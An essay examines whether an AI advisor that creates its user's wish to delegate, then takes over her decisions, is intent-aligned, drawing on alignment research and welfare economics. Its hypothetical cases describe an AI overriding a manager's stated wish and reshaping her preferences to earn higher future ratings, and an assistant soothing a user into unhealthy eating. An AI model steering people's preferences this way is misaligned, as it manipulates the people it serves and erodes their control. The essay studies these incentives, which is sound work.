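# AI advisors that lead people to want to delegate, and whether they count as intent-aligned

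## An advisor that creates the wish it then satisfies

An AI advisor recommends what a person should do and leaves the decision to them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes growing numbers of people asking chatbots questions they might once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. The user who takes the advice is the AI's principal, the economists' term for anyone who has someone else act for them. Delegation is the further step of handing a decision or task to the AI, which then decides or acts in the person's place.

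In practice, advice and delegation can be hard to tell apart. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes them by who has the final say: a traveller who asks an AI for ideas and then edits the itinerary has consulted it, while one who lets the AI's itinerary stand has delegated. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also count it as delegation when a person formally decides but adopts the AI's recommendation with little checking. They add that the evidence for delegation in their sense is uneven, because most studies record what people intend or report, and few observe what they do.

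In this case, an advisor leads its user to want to hand over her decisions and then takes them over with her approval.

Such a case can arise from the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Nobody has a formula for good advice, so developers usually rely on human judgement. People rate the system's answers, and the developer trains a second model (a preference model) to predict those ratings and uses its predictions as the reward. Some developers skip the second model and use clicks or users' own ratings as the reward. Either way, a satisfied person produces the same high reward whether the system met a wish she already had or gave her a new one that was easier to meet.

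Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a woman called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and approves of what the assistant did, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the assistant still counts as aligned, and they build the dynamic-reward model, a formal model in which a person's evaluations can change and the AI's actions can change them.

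### What "intent-aligned" means

The definition comes from "Clarifying AI alignment", a 2018 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano later used the more specific name "intent alignment", for instance in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition of intent alignment concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. That assistant may misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or be wrong about what H wants on a given day without being misaligned. Better information would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

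Christiano also specified that he meant "what H wants" *de dicto* and not *de re*, a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Read *de re*, the phrase refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, and A is not trying to get oranges. Read *de dicto*, it refers to whatever H wants. A is trying to get that but is mistaken about what H wants, so A is aligned. Christiano adds that an aligned AI also tries to do what H wants when finding out H's preferences, so it asks about apples and oranges when the matter is important enough to justify the interruption.

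Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, and two of the gaps he named bear on the advisor. One is the word "trying". He thought it a mistake to infer a system's aims from the objective that its training optimised. His example was that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people act in order to maximise it. An advisor whose training rewarded high ratings may therefore be trying to get high ratings, or trying to do something else that happened to earn them. The other gap is "what H wants", which Christiano considered more troublesome. In the discussion under the post, he explained that he meant some idealisation of a person's wants, which is hard to define, and not a narrow notion of what the person wants at present.

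The definition also doesn't specify when H must have the wants that A tries to satisfy. In the fruit example, H's taste stays the same while A learns about it, and the *de dicto* reading works well. But an assistant that aims at "whatever H wants" could satisfy H either by finding out that H likes oranges or by getting H to like apples, and the definition's wording doesn't rule out the second.

### Wants, beliefs, habits and skills

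A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, not in what she believes or can do. She can delegate more than she used to without a preference shift, and at least three other changes can look like one to an observer.

The most innocent way an advisor can create a wish to delegate is by correcting a person's belief about its accuracy. Biswas and colleagues had 240 American adults check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, ten items of each, choosing each time whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI assistant answer. A script made the AI right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and participants saw the correct answer after each item. The more accurate they believed the AI to be, the more readily they delegated. Suppose a participant begins the picture questions on her own and passes them to the AI after watching it succeed.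 She still wants right answers and has only learned where to get them. But some delegation rests on beliefs that remain uncorrected. Participants revised their estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, prescribes. They also carried impressions over between unrelated tasks: an estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting estimate about 3 points higher in the next.

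A person with a habit of delegating hands over a task before considering whether to. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults described dependence on chatbots partly in these terms, as frequent use across many contexts whether or not the tool suited them. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) recounts an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which participants worked for repeated rounds with a machine-learning decision aid and became less likely over time to overrule it when it was wrong. When the experimenters took the aid away without warning, the participants did worse than a control group that had never had it. The growing deference fits a habit, while the worse performance looks more like a skill that had faded or had never developed. The habit and the lack of skill probably reinforce each other. The aid made predictions and did not converse,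 so applying these results to chatbots is an inference.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a mathematical model, without measurements, of how people lose skill when they delegate. In the model, skill grows with practice and decays under delegation, while the tendency to delegate responds to short-run performance. The model has two stable states, one with high skill and little delegation and the other with low skill and much delegation. A manager in the second state may delegate her budget because she can no longer draw one up, although she would still rather do it herself.

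In a pure preference shift, a person's preferences change while her beliefs and abilities stay the same. For example, a manager who used to value making her own decisions now finds them a burden and wants the AI to make them, though how accurate she thinks she and the AI are has not changed.

Clean evidence of such a shift is hard to find, and even a good experiment on a related choice leaves room for doubt. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk with one of the two for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. Because assignment was random, the conversation caused the difference. But participants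 who talked with the AI also found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, so some of the change in choice, perhaps most of it, may come from correcting a mistaken belief about AI. The experiment also measured whom people chose to confide in, which is not the same as delegation.

A rough way to tell the four apart is to ask what would reverse the change. Accurate figures on the AI's performance should correct a mistaken belief, and practice should restore a skill. A habit may fade after a month without the tool, while a changed preference could last through all of this. The formal model of Carroll and colleagues does not need the distinction, since its "cognitive state" includes everything that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. That is enough for predicting ratings but may not be enough for judging the advisor, because few people would object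 to one that led its user to delegate by truthfully showing her that it made fewer mistakes than she did.

### Mara and her advisor

In a hypothetical example, a manager named Mara rates her AI advisor at the end of each month. Each month, the advisor can either support her, by laying out options and letting her decide, or take over, by making the decisions itself and presenting this as the better arrangement.

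At first Mara prefers to decide for herself, and she rates a month of support at 6 and a month of takeover at 2. One month of takeover permanently changes her preference. From then on she prefers to hand decisions over, and she rates takeover at 9 and support at 4, because support now seems to her like work somebody else could be doing.

| What Mara prefers during the month | Rating for support | Rating for takeover |
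|---|---|---|
| To decide herself | 6 | 2 |
| To hand decisions over | 4 | 9 |

Suppose the advisor's reward is the sum of Mara's ratings over 12 months. If the advisor always supports her, her preference never changes and the total is 12 × 6 = 72. If it always takes over, she rates it 2 in the first month, when she still dislikes takeover, and 9 in each of the next eleven, for a total of 2 + 11 × 9 = 101. No other sequence of actions earns as much, so every policy with the best score changes what Mara wants. This is called an influence incentive.

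Mara's satisfaction ratings are honest throughout, and in December she is more satisfied with her advisor than she would have been after a year of support. In the example, her preference has changed, but her estimates of the advisor's accuracy and of her own ability to run the department have not. The example leaves open whether the advisor's decisions are any better than hers and whether its case for the new arrangement was truthful. People who disagree about the advisor often turn out to have made different assumptions about these two points.

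### Why the wish to delegate is special

Most of the changes an advisor might make to what its user wants leave her in charge of the next choice. A listener whose music service has given her a taste for jazz still picks the next record. Satisfying Mara's wish to delegate, by contrast, means that she no longer picks the next supplier. It also gives the advisor more work and more say over what happens afterwards, possibly including the choices through which Mara might have found out that she liked the old arrangement better. Someone who has stopped making decisions also has fewer chances to compare her own with the advisor's.

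The advisor also cannot be presumed disinterested on this question. Language models lean towards AI in some of their advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for open-ended recommendations on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and AI appeared in most of the lists, usually in first place. When they changed a job's title to an AI-related one and kept every other detail the same, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) comes closer to testing delegation. The models in its experiments gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, but when they had to assign a prediction to one or the other, they tended to pick the algorithm even where the human experts had performed better. The main results date from mid-2024, and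 smaller models showed the pattern more strongly. Neither paper tested whether a model recommends handing decisions to itself, and a general lean towards AI may come from the training text rather than from any interest in a larger role.

On the other side, wanting to delegate is ordinary. People routinely hand decisions to doctors and accountants, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. An advisor that refused every request to take over a decision would fail many of its users. It is also unclear how stable the wish to delegate is. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical everyday scenarios, and leaves to later research whether they would keep the same limits on an AI's authority after delegating to it successfully.

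Mara's advisor made her want to hand over her decisions and then took them. Her satisfaction cannot settle whether the advisor is intent-aligned. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that wins compliance by shaping what she wants. Some say Mara's advisor is intent-aligned because from the second month on it does what she wants. Others say it is not, because in the first month it overrode her wishes and then changed them. A third group holds that the answer depends on how her new wish came about, particularly on whether the advisor changed her mind by means that she could accept.

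## The view that such an advisor is intent-aligned

The case for calling Mara's advisor intent-aligned starts from the fact that it does what she wants in eleven months out of twelve. The argument combines Christiano's definition with economists' arguments against paternalism and research on people's distrust of algorithms. Nobody appears to have defended the whole conclusion in print, but several authors defend one step of the argument, mostly while writing about markets or forecasting tools. Others accept that such a system is intent-aligned and take this as a reason to want a better test.

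### What she wants at the time

On the *de dicto* reading, an aligned assistant changes course when H's wants change. From February onwards Mara wants the advisor to make the decisions, so it makes them. Some of Christiano's wording supports this reading. He allows that an aligned assistant may "be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment in time", which suggests that the assistant should serve H's current wants. It would also be strange to tie the assistant to the wants H had when the work began, since it would then have to keep buying oranges after H had stopped liking them.

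This does not settle the matter, because Christiano had in mind an idealised version of what a person wants, and an idealised Mara might not want what the actual Mara wants in February.

### Respect for present wishes

If the advisor concluded in July that Mara's wish to delegate was not really hers, and handed the decisions back for her own good, she could reasonably object. She has said what she wants and knows what the arrangement involves, and the advisor would be replacing her judgement with a theory about her former self.

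Thoma (2020) refers to a definition of paternalism as a lack of deference to a person's subjective interests. She also describes a form of anti-paternalism that equates those interests with the preferences in economic models. That form does little to help Mara, because such models assume that preferences are stable and independent of context.

The economist Robert Sugden has defended a version that allows for changing preferences. Some behavioural economists model a person as a Planner, who has long-term aims, and a Doer, who acts at each moment and may depart from the plan. Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, treats the "continuing person" as the composition of her Doer selves at all points in time. On that view, the Mara of January is one self among many and has no special authority over the Mara of July, so an advisor that enforced January's wishes in July would side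 with one self against another.

Schubert (2015) objected in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that Sugden's standard dismisses self-constraint, although people who are unsure of their future preferences may want to limit their own choices. Sugden replied under the same title that people want this less often than Schubert suggests. The dispute applies to Alice, whose assistant would be carrying out her own earlier instruction if it refused her unhealthy food. Mara gave no such instruction in January, so the argument from respect is stronger in her case.

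But Sugden's standard is opportunity, and a satisfied person may have little of it. In *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (2007), he argued that opportunities to make a series of individually reasonable choices have value even when preferences shift, and his defence of markets concerns voluntary exchanges. His work supports letting Mara delegate in July and change her mind again in August, but it doesn't support the January takeover, because she never agreed to it.

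A debate about nudges shows the limits of relying on a person's present approval. A nudge steers people by how it presents their options, without removing any options. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an exchange between Sunstein and Sugden about a patient, Thomas, whose preference for or against an operation depends on whether he is focusing on its benefits or its risks. Sunstein concedes that the test does not specify a unique outcome in such a case, and that choosing between the outcomes requires some analysis of welfare.

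Like Thomas, Mara prefers takeover after a year of it, but would have preferred support if she had spent the year with that instead. Respect for her present wishes therefore gives the advisor a reason not to undo the takeover in July, but no reason to start it in January.

### Persuasion as a service

A defender can add that outside influences shape everyone's preferences, including Mara's January preference for making her own decisions. People often change their minds because of advice, and a manager who learned to delegate from a good mentor would probably thank the mentor. Critics of intent alignment grant part of this. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes openness to persuasion as a feature of human evolution and not a failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that culture shapes what people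 want, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history.

Persuasion would especially help someone who was delegating too little. *Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to distrust or reject an algorithm's advice even when it does better than human judgement. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that the tendency is often stronger among experts in a field, and that people frequently reject algorithmic advice they know to be more accurate, to their own detriment. The causes listed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) include a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes and a belief that algorithms ignore individual circumstances. An experienced manager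 may well have this tendency, and an advisor would help her by correcting her distrust with its true record.

Mara's advisor, though, changes how much she minds not deciding for herself, not how accurate she thinks it is. People who know that an algorithm is more accurate and still refuse to use it are a harder case, because their reluctance may not be an error. Some of them may be willing to give up some accuracy to make their own decisions, and an advisor that talked them out of it would be changing a preference.

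*Beyond Predictions* (2025) argues that high trust should not be the ultimate goal, and notes that excessive trust can lead people to do worse than either they or the AI would have done alone. One well-known remedy for algorithm aversion also doesn't require the AI to take over. *Healthy skepticism in AI* cites 2018 work in which people were willing to use imperfect algorithms if they could modify them, even slightly. For Mara, this would mean an advisor that drafts the budget and lets her change the figures, which is much closer to support.

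### The trouble with January

All of this protects the arrangement once Mara wants it, and in January she did not.

Christiano's definition excuses an honest mistake about her wishes, but an advisor that took over because it predicted that she would come to like it made no mistake about what she wanted in January. A defender could reply that it was trying to do what she would want for the remaining eleven months. That reply gives up the argument from respect, because it lets the advisor override a present wish for the sake of a different one, which is what made the imagined intervention in July paternalistic.

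Another option is to concede that the advisor was not aligned in January and claim only that it is aligned from February onwards. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that concerns motives. If the advisor was pursuing a year of high ratings in both months, its motives did not improve when Mara's preference changed. The fact that she wants this now is a good reason for the advisor to carry on, but it does little to explain what the advisor was trying to do when it began.

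The argument is stronger for a gentler advisor. Suppose the advisor had offered Mara a month's trial in January and warned her that managers who try this often don't want to go back, and she had agreed even though she expected to dislike the month. It would then have acted throughout on what she wanted at the time. Critics may still call this defence circular, because the advisor helped create the wish used to justify its actions, but they could no longer say that the advisor overrode her.

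### Passing a test that is too weak

Mitelut and colleagues accept that systems can be perfectly intent-aligned and still leave people with less control over their lives, and they conclude that intent alignment is not enough for safety. They write about superhuman AI and say they are not describing how to build helpful language models, but their argument carries over to Mara fairly easily.

On this view, an intent-aligned system chooses the action it expects the person to evaluate most highly, given the person's goal. It only has to make proposals that the person will accept, and does not aim directly at their well-being. People become worse at judging proposals as the proposals grow more complex, and may not notice that they are losing options. People with a few predictable goals are also easier to satisfy than people with many complicated ones, so a system that seeks high evaluations will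 tend to simplify what people want. All of this can happen even if the system does not seek power or deceive anyone.

People also might not notice that they had lost control. Mitelut and colleagues draw on research in psychology and neuroscience to argue that the feeling of being in control is fallible and can persist after actual control has gone. They therefore consider a person's sense that she is still in charge to be weak evidence that she is.

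Their definition doesn't specify a time period. If the advisor considers one month at a time, it chooses support in January, which scores 6 against 2 for takeover, and keeps choosing it because Mara's preference never changes. Takeover scores higher only over a longer period. So Mara's advisor counts as intent-aligned on their definition if it is judged by her total evaluation for the year, but not by her evaluation of the month.

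To illustrate the loss of options, Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who chooses repeatedly among four options that are all worth the same in the long run. When the value of each option drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four at similar rates over 10,000 steps. Then they added an AI that recommended the option it judged most valuable to the person, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value. Each nudge was only one two-hundredth the size of a random change, yet one option eventually crowded out the rest. Such small nudges can matter because random changes largely cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100 times the size of one change, while 10,000 nudges in one direction move it by 50 times that size. The effect was weaker but still occurred when the AI knew only the person's starting values and never updated them.

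The simulation demonstrates a mechanism but is not evidence about real advisors, because Mitelut and colleagues built in the assumption that a recommendation raises the value of what it recommends. They describe the loss of agency as a necessary result of optimising for human intent, which is too strong a claim for a toy world with four options to support. The simulation does show that the harm can occur without the AI overriding a wish. The simulated AI recommends what the person already seems to value most, and the other options still fade.

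### Putting a price on lost options

Mitelut and colleagues propose to score an AI's effect on human agency separately from how well it satisfies people. By agency they mean the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. In their formula, a person has a set of goals, and each goal *g* has a value *f(g)* that reflects both what it would contribute to her long-term well-being and her capacity to achieve it. Her agency *F* is the sum of these values:

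*F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + …*

An action changes the values, so the formula uses the sum after the action. A plain sum would let a large gain on one goal make up for the complete loss of another. Mitelut and colleagues therefore penalize any goal whose value falls, multiplying that value by a factor ζ (zeta). The AI should then choose the action with the highest total of expected evaluation and agency score. A fuller version adds up the goals of everyone the action affects, which here would include Mara's staff.

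Mara's year works as an example if the whole year counts as one action. The agency values here are invented, because the paper gives no method for measuring them. Suppose two goals matter to her. In January, running the department on her own judgement is worth 20, and having someone else run it well is worth 10. A year of support leaves both values unchanged. After a year of takeover, having the advisor run the department is worth 30, because it has learned the business. Running it herself is worth 5, because she is out of practice and her staff now go to the advisor.

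| What happens over the year | Mara's ratings | Agency score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 72 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 102 |
| Takeover, no penalty for lost ground | 101 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 136 |
| Takeover, ζ = −6 | 101 | (−6 × 5) + 30 = 0 | 101 |
| Takeover that leaves her unable to run the department at all, ζ = −6 | 101 | (−6 × 0) + 30 = 30 | 131 |
| Takeover that she can reverse at any time, ζ = −6 | 101 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 151 |

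Without a penalty, counting agency widens takeover's lead over support from 29 points to 34. With ζ at −6, support leads by one point. Mitelut and colleagues want the formula to allow for losses so serious that no gain could outweigh them, and a sufficiently negative ζ seems to do this.

The fourth row, however, shows a flaw in the formula. It multiplies the penalty by the value that remains, so a goal that has lost all its value incurs no penalty, and the advisor scores better by destroying Mara's ability to run the department than by damaging it. Multiplying the penalty by the size of the loss instead would fix this, but the total would still need a common unit for ratings and agency. In their own simulation, Mitelut and colleagues used a simpler rule, a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of an option. The limit kept the options open, a result they call trivial.

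A more basic objection is that none of this is necessary. When one of the three posted a summary of the paper online, a commenter objected that preferring agency is a paradigmatic human value, so an AI that learned human values would learn to protect it. The response was that human values are flexible, with no hard biological limits on how far they can erode, and that agency therefore needs priority and probably a place outside the ordinary optimisation. Mara's case partly supports this. In January she values making her own decisions, and an advisor that served this value would leave her in charge. By February she no longer holds that value, so an advisor that went by her current values would not protect it.

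### Delegation that people welcome

The last row of the table suggests that an agency standard allows people to hand over decisions they would be glad to lose. If Mara can take her decisions back whenever she likes, and stays able to make them, neither goal loses value and takeover earns the highest total. The standard therefore permits the use of accountants, travel agents and a good deal of AI. But it also permits the January takeover against Mara's will, provided that her options survive, so it does not account for what many people would say was wrong with the advisor's first month.

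The formula conflicts with people's wishes when options close permanently, because it has no term for consent. A manager who makes an informed decision to retire gives up the goal of running her department, and the penalty is the same as if someone had tricked her into giving it up. An advisor that followed the formula might refuse to help her retire.

Mitelut and colleagues accept some of this. They want AI systems, rather than people, to increasingly evaluate effects on agency. They also remark that AI systems that chose people's goals for them might turn out safer than systems that pursue the goals people chose. Defenders of present wishes would see this as large-scale paternalism. Mitelut and colleagues agree that people reasonably give up some liberties to live with others, but they worry about delegating nearly all agency to AI, which they doubt would ever be completely safe, and about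 who would have the authority to decide on it.

Later work is less critical of delegation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real-world use of language models, holds that deferring to an AI is not inherently a sign of disempowerment or a problem. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to wilfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and tests assistants for behaviour that supports it, such as asking clarifying questions. An assistant can support agency in this way and still accept a delegated task. *HumanAgencyBench* also considers simple measures such as thumbs-up ratings insufficient to ensure that AI is safe and beneficial, and Mara's ratings are such a measure.

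*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that depends even less on what people currently want. It scores their power to bring about any condition they might desire, partly because human goals change and are hard to identify. An advisor with this objective would gain little directly from changing how much Mara likes making decisions. It would also value powers she doesn't want to use, so if she sincerely wanted to be rid of the budget for good, she might still find the advisor unhelpful.

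### Many aligned advisors at once

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about intent alignment for a different reason. They argue that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to stop people from gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. On their account, these social systems have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems could not run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, people lose the leverage it gave them and much of the income that made their consumer choices matter.

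This argument applies even if the advisor changes no one's mind. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that give AI systems substantial control. Mara might hand over her department only because her competitors had handed over theirs, while still wishing she could run it herself. Each manager's advisor would be doing what that manager asked, yet managers as a group could end up with little say over what their firms do. Kulveit and colleagues expect that this drift can occur even while each AI system follows the local specification of its goals.

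Their claim is about designers' intentions, and Mara is a user. An AI aligned with her personally might protect her better, and *Gradual Disempowerment* lists AI delegates that advocate for people's interests among its possible remedies. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit concludes that giving everyone a personally aligned AI would help at the margin but wouldn't solve the problem. Corporations and states would have AI representatives too, with more computing power and an easier time coordinating. A person who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart its human lawyers, but Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to the company's best one. He thinks people would also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens.

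One commenter replied that personal AIs with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, which would narrow the gap. Kulveit admits the outcome is unclear. He would like a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining, and says his group cut its experiments on the question to almost nothing for lack of funding.

Since the argument would apply equally to advisors that never influenced anyone's wishes, it cannot show whether Mara's is intent-aligned, but it does affect how much comfort she could take if it were. A natural reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with well-aligned advisors could ask where a trend was leading and change course if they disliked the answer. That might work for a manager who still minded losing her say. By December, though, Mara would be asking the advisor that now makes her decisions, and she might be content with whatever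 it told her. Kulveit also writes in his post that almost all purely economic approaches to gradual disempowerment ignore where human preferences come from, a second problem that he leaves for later.

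## The view that it is not intent-aligned

The simplest argument that Mara's advisor is not intent-aligned rests on January alone. She wanted to make her own decisions that month and the advisor made them for her, so it was not trying to do what she wanted. An advisor that knew every rating she would give, including the 2 for January, would have done the same, so a lack of information does not explain the takeover.

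This timing argument does not depend on any theory of which wants are authentic. Someone can accept that Mara's December wish is as much her own as her January wish, and still hold that the advisor acted in January against what she wanted then.

A defender might answer that people want several things at once. In January Mara presumably also wanted a well-run department and fewer evenings spent on the budget, and the advisor might have been trying to give her both. This is a fair point about real managers, who may rate a month while annoyed and without thinking of their longer-term aims. But in the example, Mara's rating of 2 covers the whole month, including the free evenings.

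A more radical response is to deny that her preferences changed. The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus* that unchanging preferences can explain apparent changes in taste. Mara may always have liked a well-run department and disliked the strain of working with an unfamiliar system. Her ratings would then have risen because the strain faded over a month of takeover and delegating became easier. On this account, a year of takeover was already the better year by her preferences in January, and the advisor served them. But then she would probably have agreed to the arrangement if she had known how soon the strain would pass. The advisor could have told her this and waited for an answer. It didn't wait, which is hard to reconcile with trying to do what she wanted.

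A more serious weakness of the timing argument is that it works only against an abrupt advisor. Another advisor might draft Mara's budget in January and let her change the figures. By March the drafts rarely need changes, and by summer the advisor asks only for her signature. If she is content with each step when it comes, the advisor never acts against what she wants at the time, although by December she has handed over just as much. Anyone who thinks this advisor is also not intent-aligned needs an argument about where her contentment came from.

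### Wants that the supplier creates

Economists argued about such wants long before AI advisors existed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the usual defence of ever-rising production in rich countries, which was that people want the goods. He wrote, "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

Galbraith imagines a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. If the demons simply arrive, there is every reason to find the man his orange squash. If he cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith accepted that a society could reasonably satisfy strange wants, even those with frivolous or immoral origins. He objected only when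 the process that satisfies a want also creates it. He thought this happened passively, when people copied their neighbours' consumption, and actively, through advertising. He concluded that one can no longer assume that people are better off when production is higher.

On this argument, most of the advisor's score in Mara's case should not count. If she had kept her January tastes, twelve months of takeover would have earned 12 × 2 = 24 points. The actual total is 101, so the other 77 points come from the wish that the advisor created. Without them, takeover scores 24 points, far below the 72 for support.

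Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted Galbraith's premise and rejected his conclusion. He thought people's innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex, and that they learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. If learned wants counted for little, so would music, painting and literature, because nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them. His own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to give pupils a taste for literature and even employ writers to do it, and Hayek asked whether that was reprehensible.

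This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses Mara's new wish because she learned it from the advisor. But while Hayek thought production obviously influences what people want, he denied that a particular producer can "deliberately determine" the wants of particular consumers. He conceded that if producers could do that, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

Hayek argued from facts about markets that no producer can determine what consumers want. Many producers compete to influence the same consumer, so one producer's success depends on what the others do, and the consumer still chooses among all their offers. Even someone who heard from only one producer would soon see what other people preferred, and Hayek thought their example would have much more influence than the producer.

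Mara has none of this protection. She has one advisor, a month of takeover is certain to change her preference, and no colleague influences her. By February, choosing a rival advisor might be one of the decisions she has handed over. The example therefore meets Hayek's condition by construction, so it is no evidence that any real advisor does. A manager with outspoken colleagues and two competing chatbots is much closer to Hayek's consumer.

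Part of Galbraith's argument holds even where Hayek's protections apply. Hayek showed that a learned taste can be worth satisfying, but not that the pleasure of satisfying it justifies teaching it. A pupil's love of Austen is a good reason to stock Austen in the library, but a poor reason for having taught Austen instead of Trollope, since a pupil taught Trollope might have loved him just as much. Teachers have to defend a syllabus on other grounds, such as what the books teach about people. A defender of the advisor would likewise need something other than Mara's ratings, perhaps evidence that her department runs better. The example includes no such evidence, and the advisor's reward isn't based on anything of the kind.

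However, the circularity is a fault in the justification, and intent alignment concerns motives. Someone can act for another person's sake and justify it badly afterwards. Galbraith's argument undermines the best evidence that the advisor was trying to do what Mara wanted, but it doesn't show that the advisor was trying to do something else.

### Old tastes or new

One way around the circularity is to judge the change by people's tastes both before and after it, and see whether the two judgments agree. *Advertising and Welfare* (Dixit and Norman, 1978) does this for advertising that changes consumers' tastes. It finds that sellers advertise more than is good for society, even by the later tastes and even if the resulting monopoly profits count as part of society's welfare. The later tastes would seem to favour the advertiser, so this result is hard to dismiss as a preference for the old ones.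 The paper also finds that the case that advertising is excessive is stronger under oligopoly than under monopoly, and stronger still under monopolistic competition.

For example, a firm might make mugs for $6 each and sell 100 of them at $10, for a profit of $400. A $150 campaign would make people like the mugs more, so the firm could sell 110 at $11. Its profit would still be $400 (110 × $5 − $150), so the campaign would just break even.

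If we judge both cases by the tastes people have after the campaign, the first 100 mugs are worth the same with or without it. The only gain is ten extra mugs, each worth about $11 to its buyer and costing $6 to make. That is a gain of $50 for an outlay of $150, so society loses $100. The firm doesn't bear this loss, because buyers cover it by paying an extra dollar for each of the 100 mugs they would have bought anyway.

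The calculation works only if both sides of the comparison use the same set of tastes, and the advisor's score mixes two. Its 101 points for takeover come mostly from Mara's new tastes, while its 72 points for support come entirely from her old ones. Using her old tastes from January throughout, support earns 72 and takeover 24. Using her new tastes throughout, support earns 12 × 4 = 48 and takeover 12 × 9 = 108. Since her old tastes favour support and her new tastes favour takeover, the comparison that counted against advertising does not settle the advisor's case.

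The mechanism is also missing, since Mara pays nothing in the example and the advisor gains only her ratings. It would be present if the vendor charged more for takeover than for support. Part of the vendor's gain would then be Mara's money, and the vendor could profit from promoting takeover even where the promotion cost more than it was worth.

Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare: Comment*, showed that the result fails when there is more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman assumed that the people who would value the goods most after the advertising were already getting them before it. Where that is false, advertising can do some good by moving goods to those people. Mara is a single consumer, so Shapiro's point does not help her advisor. It might help a vendor with thousands of customers, if the vendor's promotion led the managers who would most enjoy delegating to start doing so.

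Sometimes persuasion leaves people worse off by both their old tastes and their new ones. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011) describes two groups of traders, one of which spends part of its goods on persuading the other to value what it sells. The persuaders then trade on better terms, and can end up with more of both goods than they would have had otherwise. Since persuasion adds nothing to the total, the others must then have less of both, which is worse by any ordinary tastes.

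When the two rankings conflict, Steedman asks whether one deserves more weight. There is a case for the new ranking if the persuader replaced false beliefs with true ones, because satisfying well-informed preferences is plausibly worth more than satisfying ill-informed ones. This argument does not apply to Mara, whose beliefs about the advisor's accuracy and her own ability stayed the same. A similar argument about a change in deeper preferences would need a true ranking of ways to live, and Steedman doubts that even a determined believer in moral truth could take that idea very far. Following the economist Michael McPherson, he adds that one must ask how people came to have their preferences, even when both rankings agree.

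### A change made for the sake of later ratings

Neither ranking reflects why the advisor changed Mara's preference. In January the advisor lost 4 points by taking over, because she rated the month 2 instead of 6. It then gained 3 points in each of the next eleven months, which she rated 9 instead of 6, for a net gain of 29 points (101 versus 72). If January had not changed her preference, taking over would have lost 4 points every month, and the advisor would have scored higher by supporting her. Changing her preference was therefore the means by which the advisor scored higher. The change was not a side effect, as it would be if an accountant did the books so well that the client lost interest in bookkeeping.

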